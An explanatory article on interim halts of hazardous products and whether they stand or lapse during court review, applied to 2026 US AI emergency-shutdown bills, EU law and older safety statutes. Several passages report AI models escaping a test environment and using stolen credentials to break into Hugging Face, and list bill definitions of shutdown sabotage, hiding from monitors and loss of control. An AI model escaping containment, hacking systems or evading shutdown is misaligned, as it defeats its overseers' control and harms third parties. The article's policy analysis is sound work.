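# Interim suspension of hazardous products while courts decide, and rules that release them by default

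## What an interim halt is, and what the default decides

An interim halt is an order that takes a product off the market, or restricts it, before anyone has finally decided whether it is dangerous. Governments have long used such orders against medicines, food, aircraft, toys and household appliances, and in 2026 American lawmakers and companies drafted rules for using them against artificial intelligence. The dispute over the danger may take weeks or years to settle, and the default is the rule that sets the product's status in the meantime.

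Suppose that a safety agency receives three reports of portable heaters catching fire at night, one of them fatal. The agency's engineers blame the thermostat, but the manufacturer's engineers have tested it and blame cheap extension leads. Winter has begun, forty thousand heaters are in warehouses, and the judge deciding the case needs two months to hear the experts. No later ruling can undo the effects of selling the heaters, or not selling them, during those two months. If sales continued and the agency was right, people may have died. Lawyers and economists would call that a wrongful release, meaning the continued sale or use of a product that someone should have stopped. The opposite error is a wrongful halt, the suspension of a product that was safe enough to stay on the market. In that case, the manufacturer was right but has lost its winter sales and perhaps its business.

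Every procedure for such a dispute has to settle who must go to court, and what happens to the product if the court has not ruled by a given day. Going to court takes money and time, so whoever has to do it is at a disadvantage. A small manufacturer may never sue over an order it thinks mistaken, and a short-staffed agency may never sue over a heater it thinks lethal. Under a default-to-suspension rule, the halt stays in force until a court or agency lifts it. Under a default-to-release rule, if no court or agency has confirmed the halt by a set date, the order lapses, meaning that it ends automatically, and shops may sell the product again.

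### The legal tools

An agency order is a command that a government body issues under a statute. No judge has to approve it first, and it usually binds the company as soon as the company receives it. Under some statutes, the agency first issues a short provisional order based on a preliminary view of the danger. It may then issue a final order based on full findings, and the company can challenge that order in court.

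A judge can also issue a temporary restraining order, which lasts days and doesn't require a full hearing of both sides first. Under Rule 65 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an order issued without notice to the other side lasts at most 14 days, and the judge may extend it for good cause by up to another 14. The total of 28 days is less than half of what the heater case needs. A preliminary injunction covers the rest because it lasts until the court decides the case, but it is harder to get. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the US Supreme Court required the party seeking one to show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the injunction serves the public interest. An agency that cannot halt sales itself would seek an injunction against the manufacturer,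 while a manufacturer already under an agency order would seek one against the agency.

A stay is a court's suspension of an order while it reviews that order. It differs from an injunction, in which a judge directs someone to do something or to stop doing it.

Legal systems differ on whether a company gets this relief merely by filing its challenge. In Germany, an objection or a lawsuit against an administrative order normally suspends the order, although the authority can declare it immediately enforceable in the public interest. A company that challenges an EU institution's act in the EU courts gets a suspension only if the judges grant one. Under US federal law, the company generally has to ask the agency or the court to postpone the order, and has to give reasons. In the heater case, a manufacturer with a weak challenge can still sell through the winter if filing suspends the order and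 no exception applies.

The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. It is easy to confuse with the default, which determines which side loses if the decision is late. A legislature can set the two independently. For example, it can require the agency to prove that the heater is dangerous and still keep the heater off the shelves in the meantime.

### Four designs

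Most procedures follow one of the four designs below or mix them. The table applies each design to the heaters, assuming the judge is still reading expert reports on day 60. The 45-day lapse and the 30-day waiting period (a fixed time between notifying the government of a product and being free to release it) are examples.

| Design | Who acts first | Can shops sell the heaters on day 60? | Who gains from delay |
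|---|---|---|---|
| Halt stands during review | The agency issues an order; the maker must sue | No, unless a judge grants a stay | The agency |
| Halt lapses unless confirmed | The agency issues an order; someone must confirm it | Yes; the order lapsed on day 45 | The agency until day 45, the maker after it |
| Only a court can halt | The agency sues | Yes, unless a judge grants a temporary order | The maker |
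| Product waits before release | The maker notifies the government | Yes; the waiting period ended on day 30 | The maker, once it has given notice |

The default in the last column affects how people behave during the case. An agency whose order stands indefinitely has little reason to hurry its engineers, while a manufacturer that only has to reach day 45 has a strong incentive to ask for more documents and another hearing. It also matters who confirms the halt. If it lapses unless a judge confirms it, the agency must persuade an outsider in time. If the agency can confirm its own order, the deadline still usefully makes it write down its reasons, but it doesn't have to convince anyone else.

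A waiting period gives the agency time to examine a product before anyone owns one, but it is not enough on its own. If the agency objects to the product and the maker won't back down, the agency still needs either the power to order a halt or a court it can ask for one, so lawmakers still have to choose among the other designs.

The question became urgent for AI in the summer of 2026. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department used export controls to block access to new Anthropic models and that, a month later, an OpenAI model broke out of its testing environment. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* pointed out that the United States had no clear, public process for restricting a privately developed model, and several groups began drafting one.

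Their drafts follow three of the four designs. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, clearly follows the design in which a halt stands during review. Once the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a serious AI incident has occurred, the Secretary may order the company to respond, up to and including a shutdown. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but asking does not stay the order. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiry date for the order and no deadline for the court, so a shutdown could last as long as the court takes to rule.

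A provisional order from the Secretary of Commerce under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would instead lapse after 45 days at most, unless the Secretary replaced it with a final order first. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, relaying a report by Politico, describes an Anthropic draft under which Commerce officials would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, even after finding an imminent risk. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic has confirmed it is circulating the text.

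The nearest AI example of the fourth design, in which products wait before release, is older and weaker. An executive order of June 2, 2026, ten days before the export controls, set up a framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that earlier drafts had reportedly set 90 days. On paper no developer has to take part, so there is no legal waiting period. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the June export controls made the arrangement voluntary in name only.

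### What it means to halt an AI model

These proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Most bills define them by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. The FRONTIER Act uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, while the AI Kill Switch Act covers models trained with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at market prices.

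A model consists largely of parameters, also called weights, which are a very large set of numbers adjusted in training. They determine how the model turns an input into an output. Running the model to get an answer is called inference. Whether anyone can halt a model depends mostly on who holds its weights.

The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on computers it owns or rents and answers requests that customers send over the internet, so it can halt the model by no longer answering them. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the service, disabling one capability, or moving whatever depends on the model to a backup or an earlier version. These steps matter because an abrupt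 shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure that relies on the model, a risk the bill also requires the Secretary to consider.

A hosted model is easier to halt than a heater. An order against the heaters stops sales but leaves thousands of them in use, and a recall reaches only the owners who hear of it and respond. A developer can cut off a hosted model for every user at once and restore access about as quickly. But if the developer has not built the means to carry out a narrow order, it may have to suspend the model for everyone. When the June order barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users that evening, according to the Atlantic Council.

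An order that covers only sales would still let the developer's own staff and automated systems inside the company use the model. That is a serious gap if the danger is that the model escapes control. The OpenAI incident in July began in a testing environment, where no customer was involved. The FRONTIER Act addresses this gap by covering development, deployment and internal use. The AI Kill Switch Act applies to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws), and it is unclear whether that would include a model that breaks out of a test. Compliance is also harder to check for internal use. Anyone with an account can see whether a hosted service responds, but the government needs audits, usage data or inspectors in the building to learn whether a company's own researchers have stopped using a model. The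 AI Kill Switch Act provides for all three.

A halt can also stop training, before there is a finished model to sell. Developers routinely save partly trained weights, so they can usually resume a run later. They mainly lose time and the use of their hardware, and the time may matter more to a company in a close race. The AI Kill Switch Act's list of actions does not include training, but the list is not exhaustive.

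An interim halt requires an order, so a voluntary pause does not count as one. On November 30, 2026, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Nobody had ordered the pause, so there is nothing to challenge and no default, and the company can resume when it likes.

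An open-weight model is different because the developer publishes its parameters for anyone to download. A downloaded copy runs on its holder's hardware without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot stop it by refusing requests or suspending an account. The holder can also copy the files, alter them and pass them on. A government can still forbid the developer to publish further versions, order websites within its reach to take the files down, and stop companies from offering the model as a service. These measures make the model harder to find, but they do not recall copies already made.

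Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) compares the problem with the US government's attempt in the 1990s to restrict exports of strong encryption, which failed largely because the software had become freely available around the world. According to the article, AI differs in two ways for now. Providers of the leading proprietary models control access to them, and most frontier models need data-centre hardware, so a stolen or downloaded copy is of little use to anyone without the resources of a large corporation or a state. The hardware barrier looks less durable than the control of access. The article reports that open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen keep climbing the performance rankings, often with much lower hardware requirements.

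The default therefore matters far more for open models than for hosted ones. If an order against the heaters lapses on day 45 and the court rules for the agency on day 60, shops have sold heaters for fifteen days. With a hosted model, users have had fifteen days of access, and the developer can then cut them off, although any harm done in those days remains. If the developer publishes the weights on day 46, a ruling on day 60, or even on day 47, comes too late to keep them out of circulation. An interim halt can contain an open model only if it takes effect before publication and lasts until the case is decided.

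The AI Kill Switch Act largely does not address this problem. It covers companies that offer a model through an API, a hosted service or a similar mechanism and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so it seems to exclude developers that only publish weights. The Secretary would have to update the definitions every year, taking into account, among other factors, how companies make their weights available.

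## The view that a halt should stand while courts review it

One argument for letting a halt stand is that some hazards do their damage in hours, while a judge needs weeks to read expert reports. Anadolu Agency reported that in July 2026 two OpenAI models bypassed the restrictions of a test environment and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. No court could have heard a case about those models before the break-in was over. If the government can act only after a ruling, or if its order ends while the judge is still reviewing the evidence, the ruling may come too late to prevent harm. A judge can lift a halt later, but nobody can recall model weights once strangers have downloaded them.

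Supporters of this default also trust the agency more than the court on the facts. An agency employs people who test heaters or AI models, and they have usually studied the evidence before the order goes out. A judge at an emergency hearing has a few days, hears experts who contradict each other, and cannot test the product. If the judge had to decide immediately whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the answer might depend on which side explained itself better. Keeping the product off the market gives the judge time to understand the dispute.

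Supporters also do not want a company that profits from delay to control the pace of the case. If the halt stands, the company wants an early hearing and has a reason to hand over its test results promptly. It also has a reason to fix a real fault, because a repair may put the product back on sale sooner than a judgment would.

The obvious drawback is that the agency now benefits from delay even when its order is wrong. It therefore matters a great deal how a company can get relief from a mistaken or outdated order. The company may be able to show the agency that the danger has gone, or persuade a judge to grant a stay. The laws that already keep a halt in place during review differ considerably on both.

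### Mines, British workplaces and the EU

United States federal mine safety law has one of the strictest versions of this rule. Under section 107(a) of the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, an inspector who finds an imminent danger must order the operator to take miners out of the affected area and keep them out. The Act defines an imminent danger as a condition or practice that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before anyone can fix it. The inspector does not need a judge's approval first. The operator has 30 days to challenge the order before the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent tribunal, and the miners stay out in the meantime. The commission can grant temporary relief from some other orders under the Act, but not from imminent-danger orders.

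Such a strict rule is workable because the order can be lifted quickly. It covers only the dangerous part of the mine, and it ends when an inspector finds that the danger has gone. If methane has built up in one tunnel, the operator can improve the ventilation, the inspector can take another reading, and work may restart the same day without anyone winning a case. AI models have no equivalent of a gas meter. Officials who feared that a model could help with a major cyberattack would need new tests to show that a fix had worked, and the developer might dispute those tests as fiercely as it had disputed the danger.

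Congress has chosen this default for only some hazards. The Environmental Protection Agency can suspend a pesticide immediately in an emergency, but its emergency orders under the Clean Air Act expire unless it goes to court. The Labor Department has to ask a judge for an injunction against an imminent danger in a factory.

In British workplace law, whether a safety notice stands during an appeal depends on how serious the risk is. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, an inspector who thinks an employer is breaking safety law can serve an improvement notice, which gives the employer at least 21 days to put things right. An inspector who thinks an activity carries a risk of serious personal injury can serve a prohibition notice, even if no law has been broken. This notice stops the activity, immediately if the inspector so declares. The employer can appeal against either notice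 to an employment tribunal. An appeal suspends an improvement notice until the tribunal has decided, but a prohibition notice stays in force unless the tribunal agrees to suspend it at the employer's request.

Inspectors sometimes make mistakes, which an appeal can correct. In 2013 an inspector visited a Chevron oil platform in the North Sea, judged that corrosion had made the stairways to the helicopter deck unsafe, and served a prohibition notice. Chevron then had the metal tested, and it passed. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court ruled that a tribunal may consider such later evidence as well as what the inspector knew on the day. An inspector can therefore stop work on an honest judgment, and either side can bring newer evidence to the appeal.

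In the European Union, Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets this default for almost everything the institutions do. To have a halt suspended, a company must show that it has an arguable case and that it will suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment. The judge then weighs the interests on each side. Unless a financial loss threatens the company's survival, EU judges do not normally treat it as irreparable, because damages can make up for it later. A large AI developer would struggle to show that halting a single model threatens its survival.

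The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds two procedures. One, in Article 79, covers AI systems that threaten health, safety or fundamental rights. Each member state has a market surveillance authority, which polices the safety of products on sale. If that authority finds that such a system breaks the Act, it must tell the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company fails to act, the authority must take provisional measures, which can include a ban on the national market, and notify the European Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified. Otherwise, the Commission decides within six months whether it is.

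The halt is thus confirmed if officials stay silent. This is unusual, and it favours the authority even more than the mine-safety rule does, because nobody has to find again that the danger exists. But Article 278 does not govern a company's challenge to a national authority, which goes to a national court under national rules. In a country like Germany, such a challenge may therefore suspend the halt by default.

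Article 93 lets the Commission itself "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, a category that includes frontier models. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make the provider's own commitments binding instead of having the model withdrawn. Article 93 sets no expiry date for a restriction. Because the Commission is an EU institution, a lawsuit would leave the restriction in force unless the judges suspended it.

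### The FRONTIER Act, from the first order to the court

The most detailed American version of this view is section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on July 23, 2026. Under the bill, a halt stays in force however long a court takes to rule, but it ends by default if the agency is too slow to act.

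The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model on finding that its development, deployment or internal use presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, and it must arise in one of three ways. The model might give help that is not publicly available towards a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. It might, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage, and the Secretary could not base a finding on a model giving out information that people can readily find elsewhere.

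The bill sets a lower bar for "imminent" than mine safety law does. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the deaths need not be close. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the bill sets no minimum probability. Under this wording, a Secretary could arguably halt a model today because it might help someone finish a weapon next year. Supporters would see that as the purpose of the power, since building a weapon takes time and intervention is most useful early. The wording also leaves a great deal to the judgment of one official.

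The Secretary could order the model removed altogether, or restrict it only for particular users, purposes or means of access, or only while a specified safeguard is missing. The order would also apply to versions that the developer had trained further, compressed or merged with another model and, unless the order excluded them, to later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted in concert with them. It appears not to bind a stranger who independently runs a downloaded copy.

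The procedure starts with a provisional order, which the Secretary can issue after only a preliminary determination. The Secretary must first give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. If the risk is too imminent, the Secretary can skip these steps, but must explain why in writing and promptly afterwards offer the chance to fix the problem. The order takes effect when it is formally served on the developer. It must describe the source of the danger, the conditions for lifting the restrictions and, if the developer could fix the problem, how to do so.

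The developer then has 10 days to apply for an expedited hearing. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of receiving the application, and must show the developer all the information behind the order. The Secretary also bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order, a standard the bill does not define. The Secretary may pick a hearing officer to preside. The developer therefore has a real chance to see and answer the case against it, but the hearing takes place before the same department that made the case.

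To keep the model suspended for longer, the Secretary needs a final order, which requires a full written finding. If the Commerce Department has published methods for assessing this kind of risk, the Secretary must apply them first. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. The bill sets no limit on the number of renewals.

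The table shows the longest possible route to the end of the first final order, assuming the developer applies for a hearing on the last day and sues the day after the final order.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to apply for a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide on that application |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order |
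| 46 | The developer sues |
| 56 | Last day for the court to set a schedule |
| 135 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |
| No set day | The court rules |

A model can therefore be off the market for 135 days (45 plus 90) before any renewal. A developer can shorten this slightly by applying for a hearing on day 0. The Secretary must then decide by day 30. The provisional order lapses seven days after the decision, so a final order has to follow by day 37 and would expire by day 127.

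No court may review, suspend or limit the provisional order until a final order exists. The bill makes an exception for a claim that section 8, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. A developer that thinks the Secretary has misread the evidence has to wait. If the Secretary withdraws the provisional order on day 44, there will be no final order, and it seems no court could ever decide whether the evidence justified those 44 days. Six weeks without its newest model could be a serious loss for a company with close competitors, and the only official who would have examined its objection is the Secretary, who issued the order.

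The deadlines bind the Secretary. If the developer has asked for a hearing and the Secretary has not decided by day 45, the provisional order lapses and the model may return, because the Secretary cannot issue a final order before deciding. The bill also forbids a second provisional order against the same or substantially similar activity unless it rests on materially different facts. Because a final order is possible only while a provisional one is in force, a Secretary who misses the deadline cannot halt the model again on the old evidence. Without this ban, officials could issue one 45-day order after another without ever making a full finding or facing a judge.

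The courts have no comparable deadline for ruling. The developer can sue only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must expedite the case "to the greatest possible extent" and set a schedule within 10 days of filing. An appeal goes to the federal appeals court there, which must also expedite the case. Filing the lawsuit does not stay the order, so the halt can last throughout the litigation if the Secretary keeps renewing it.

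A stay would also be hard to obtain. The district court may set aside, limit, suspend or stay a final order only if it determines that the order is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. A judge applying that standard asks whether the Secretary considered the relevant evidence and gave a rational explanation, and will uphold a reasonable decision even if the judge would have decided differently. A company seeking an ordinary preliminary injunction has to show that it will probably win, but section 8 seems to require the judge to conclude that the order is unlawful before suspending it even for a week.

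American judges also normally apply this standard to the evidence the agency had when it decided. A developer whose model passed new tests after the final order, as Chevron's stairs did, might therefore have to take the results back to the Secretary. The bill lets a developer apply at any time to have the order rescinded. The Secretary must answer within 14 days, and must lift the order if its stated conditions have been met or the risk has passed. A mine operator has a similar way to get an order lifted quickly, though a mine inspector usually has much less to interpret.

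Renewals complicate the court case further. If a judge takes three months over a lawsuit filed on day 46, the first final order will expire at about the time of the ruling. A renewal counts as a new final order with its own findings, so the developer may need to challenge that one too. The 90-day limit is still useful because it requires the Secretary to review the evidence again and sign a new explanation, although the Secretary alone decides whether to renew.

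Section 8 would also become the only lawful means by which any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could sue to block any other measure taken wholly or substantially on that ground. The Commerce Department could not again use export controls as it did against two Anthropic models in June 2026 if officials gave catastrophic risk as their reason. Without this rule, the Secretary could avoid the deadlines by letting an order lapse on day 45 and restricting the model under export law on day 46. But the rule depends on the reason officials give, so those who said they were keeping a model from a foreign rival, and did not mention catastrophe, could argue that section 8 did not apply.

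A company that defied an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a person who wilfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years. In an enforcement case, the company could not argue in its defense that the final order was invalid. To challenge the order, it would have to comply and bring its own lawsuit.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On the same day as the FRONTIER Act, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a second U.S. House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

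The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. One kind is sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a model down. Another is conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. A third is a model's concealment of a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The last is a loss-of-control scenario, in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include a model that changes its own safety restrictions without permission or gains unauthorised access to its own weights.

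This trigger is harder to meet than the one in the FRONTIER Act in one respect, because an incident must already have occurred and a frightening test result would not be enough. It is easier to meet in another, because three of the four kinds of incident require no injury or damage. The definition of loss of control is especially wide. Read literally, it might cover a customer-service model that had learned to end conversations quickly when its operator wanted it to solve problems.

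The bill deals with this breadth by requiring any ordered action to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. For the customer-service model, that might mean disabling a feature instead of shutting the model down. After receiving an order, the company must preserve the weights and operating records, tell affected users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. Without the preserved records, neither the company nor the government could show a court what the model had done.

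Under the bill, a company would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions and up to $2 million a day for other violations. The Secretary would first have to hold a hearing and weigh factors including how serious the violation was and whether the company had tried in good faith to comply. A violation caused by a technical defect would not count if the company corrected the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is a strange gap in a bill meant to guarantee that shutdown mechanisms work. Taken at face value, it could excuse a company whose mechanism failed when the government ordered it to be used, provided that the company repaired it within a month.

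The company can petition the federal appeals court in Washington without first asking the Secretary to reconsider, and could in principle do so on the first day. The bill sets no standard of review and does not provide for expedited review. It also does not mention a stay by the court, so the company would have to rely on the court's general powers to get one. If the judges declined to suspend the order, the Secretary would have no duty to look at the evidence again.

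| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA |
| What it requires | An imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has occurred |
| When it expires | After 45 days, then after each 90 days unless renewed | Never |
| When the maker can first go to court over the facts | After a final order, which may come as late as day 45 | At once |
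| Highest civil penalty | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |
| Prison | Up to ten years for wilful violations | None |

A company confident of its case might prefer an order under the AI Kill Switch Act, because it could take its evidence to a judge immediately. If it expected the judges to be slow or deferential, it might prefer the FRONTIER Act, under which the Secretary has to justify the order again every 90 days. A single law could offer both early access to a court and an expiry date.

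### Critics, sponsors and the state of the bills

The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act argue mainly from the events of the summer. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's models, and presents the bill as a response to both that episode and the OpenAI break-in. The bill's text only partly supports this. It excludes structured testing, which may leave out the OpenAI break-in, as Anadolu Agency also noted. The worry about Anthropic's models was that they were too good at hacking, but the bill's list of incidents does not include having a dangerous capability.

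Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), backs the bill as a way for the government to act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill uses the words "credible risk" only about the graduated measures, from slowing a model to shutting it down, that the Secretary must consider when writing rules for companies. The Secretary can issue an emergency order only after an incident. This should trouble anyone who wants a halt to stay in force during court review because harm can occur before a judge rules, since it may also occur before the Secretary can act.

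Other arguments in the same announcement concern the ability to shut a model down more than what should happen by default during a court case. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, another supporter, compares the bill to the brakes that let a car go fast, and expects developers with reliable controls to win customers. According to Lieu's office, a poll by the AI Policy Institute found that 86 per cent of voters support requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. Someone could support that requirement and still think a shutdown order should lapse unless a judge confirms it. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu argues for speed because advanced models with closed weights were already hacking other companies without authorisation.

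Critics of the FRONTIER Act have concentrated on sections other than the one on emergency orders, but some of their objections bear on whether those orders would work. In ARI's *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, Carson welcomed some changes from an earlier draft but objected to the clause that overrides state law. ARI also complained that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. An employee may well be the first to see a danger, and an emergency power is of little use if the Secretary learns of it too late.

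The bill provides for one early warning, from the licensed outside organisations that assess the largest developers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), these assessors must refer a model to the Secretary within 72 hours of determining that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years must hire such an assessor. The Secretary could halt a smaller company's model, but no assessor would have to refer it.

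A stronger objection is that the agency may lack expertise. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the complaint in its title. The office belongs to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary would appoint, and the sponsors' summary mentions no budget for it. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary before making a finding but may ignore the advice, and can issue a provisional order without any technical assessment. The argument that judges should leave a halt in place because the agency knows more is much weaker if the agency has few engineers and the person who signs the order can ignore them. A developer will often understand its own model better than either the agency or the judge. The Secretary must disclose the government's evidence for the hearing, but section 8 contains no matching power to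 make the developer disclose its own. The AI Kill Switch Act is better in this respect because it lets the Secretary issue subpoenas and conduct inspections.

The sponsors answer that they have kept the bill narrow. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte says that focusing on the largest developers and most advanced models protects the public and still gives companies clear rules. Trahan has conceded more to critics of the clause on state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on November 19 she released an outline under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive, and that the full text was still unpublished ten days later. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report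 that her new version would also expand incident reporting, and that she may advance it without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Neither account mentions any change to the emergency orders.

Neither bill had become law by the start of December 2026. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties in mid-November, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) by the law firm Crowell & Moring, which also expects Lieu to keep pushing the AI Kill Switch Act. Any bill not passed before the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027 dies, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped to pass an AI bill from the summer before that date. This may not be the FRONTIER Act, because the bill Vedomosti describes would spend $100 million a year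 on a standards centre in the Commerce Department, which does not match the FRONTIER Act's summary.

In the new Congress, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, as Lau and colleagues report, but a Republican president can still veto bills they pass. Moran, the Republican sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, will help lead a new cross-party caucus on AI safety, which already has more than two dozen members. Its members plan to help write AI bills. When a system malfunctions or someone compromises it, they also plan to find out quickly what happened and inform Congress's response.

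## The view that a halt should lapse unless a court confirms it

Under either House bill, a company's model could stay suspended until the courts ruled, even if the company's objection was sound. Supporters of a default-to-release rule would let officials act just as quickly but require them to persuade a judge soon afterwards. The product would return to the market if the officials failed to do so or never tried.

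In the heater case, the agency could stop sales on the afternoon the third fire report arrived, but the order would soon lapse unless the agency convinced a judge who had not signed it and whose reputation did not depend on it. The danger would not continue while everyone waited for a hearing, and an official who refused to admit a mistake could not keep a mistaken order in force for a year.

The rule also moves the cost of going to court from the company to the agency, which has lawyers and should already have the evidence. A judge therefore reviews every halt that lasts, including those against companies that could not have afforded to sue.

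Officials who know that a judge will soon read the file also have a reason to prepare it properly and to ask for no more than they can defend. If their case turns out to be weak, they can let the order lapse without conceding anything. This is convenient for everyone when the order was wrong, but an agency can also let a good order lapse because it has too few lawyers.

The US Supreme Court read deadlines of this kind into a customs law in *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), and legislatures have written them into ordinary safety statutes. In three of these statutes, small differences in wording change who has to act and by when.

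### Air pollution: 60 days, then a lawsuit

Section 303 of the Clean Air Act, in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, makes a lawsuit the normal response to dangerous pollution. If the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has evidence that a source "is presenting an imminent and substantial endangerment" to public health, welfare or the environment, it may ask a federal district court to stop the pollution immediately. The EPA may issue its own order only if a lawsuit could not protect people promptly enough. Before doing either, it must consult state and local authorities and try to confirm its information.

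An order takes effect as soon as EPA issues it and lasts at most 60 days. If EPA sues within that time, the order continues for another 14 days, or for longer if the court allows. To keep the halt in force after day 74, EPA therefore needs a judge to act, but the judge can extend the order without deciding the whole case. The section sets no test for granting an extension. The FRONTIER Act would forbid a second order on the same evidence, but this section does not, so officials might try to start another 60 days on day 61.

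Under the 1970 version of the section, EPA could only sue. Adashek recounts in *Part 1*, a legal history of the section, that EPA did so in 1971 and obtained a temporary restraining order against 23 industrial sources of pollution in Birmingham, Alabama. In 1977 Congress let the agency issue its own orders, but they lasted only 24 hours, or 48 if it sued. Congress set the present, much longer periods in 1990. Adashek takes these changes as evidence that Congress wanted a broad and powerful tool. A longer period is also more practical, because in 24 hours lawyers can barely draft a complaint and engineers can test almost nothing. A very short limit therefore pushes an agency to sue before it investigates.

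### Food: three days, and compensation for mistakes

In Britain, section 12 of the *Food Safety Act 1990* lets an inspector serve an emergency prohibition notice if satisfied that a food business poses an imminent risk of injury to health. The notice may close the premises or ban a process or piece of equipment. It lapses after three days, counting the day of service, unless the inspector applies to a magistrates' court (in Scotland, to a sheriff) for an order confirming the prohibition. The inspector must also warn the owner at least a day before applying, so an inspector who serves a notice on Monday must give the warning by Tuesday and apply by Wednesday. Emergency notices under separate hygiene rules have the same three-day limit, according to Caterer Licensee.

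Once the officer has applied, the notice stays in force until the court decides or the officer abandons the application. Section 12 sets no deadline for the court, so after the third day the Act effectively has a default-to-suspension rule. A café owner is well protected if the officer never goes to court, but not if the court is slow to decide.

The owner has another protection, which is rare in safety law. The authority must compensate the owner for any loss caused by obeying the notice unless the officer applied to the court in time and the court declares that the risk existed when the officer served the notice. The authority must pay even if the officer made an honest mistake. An arbitrator settles any dispute over whether the authority owes compensation, or how much.

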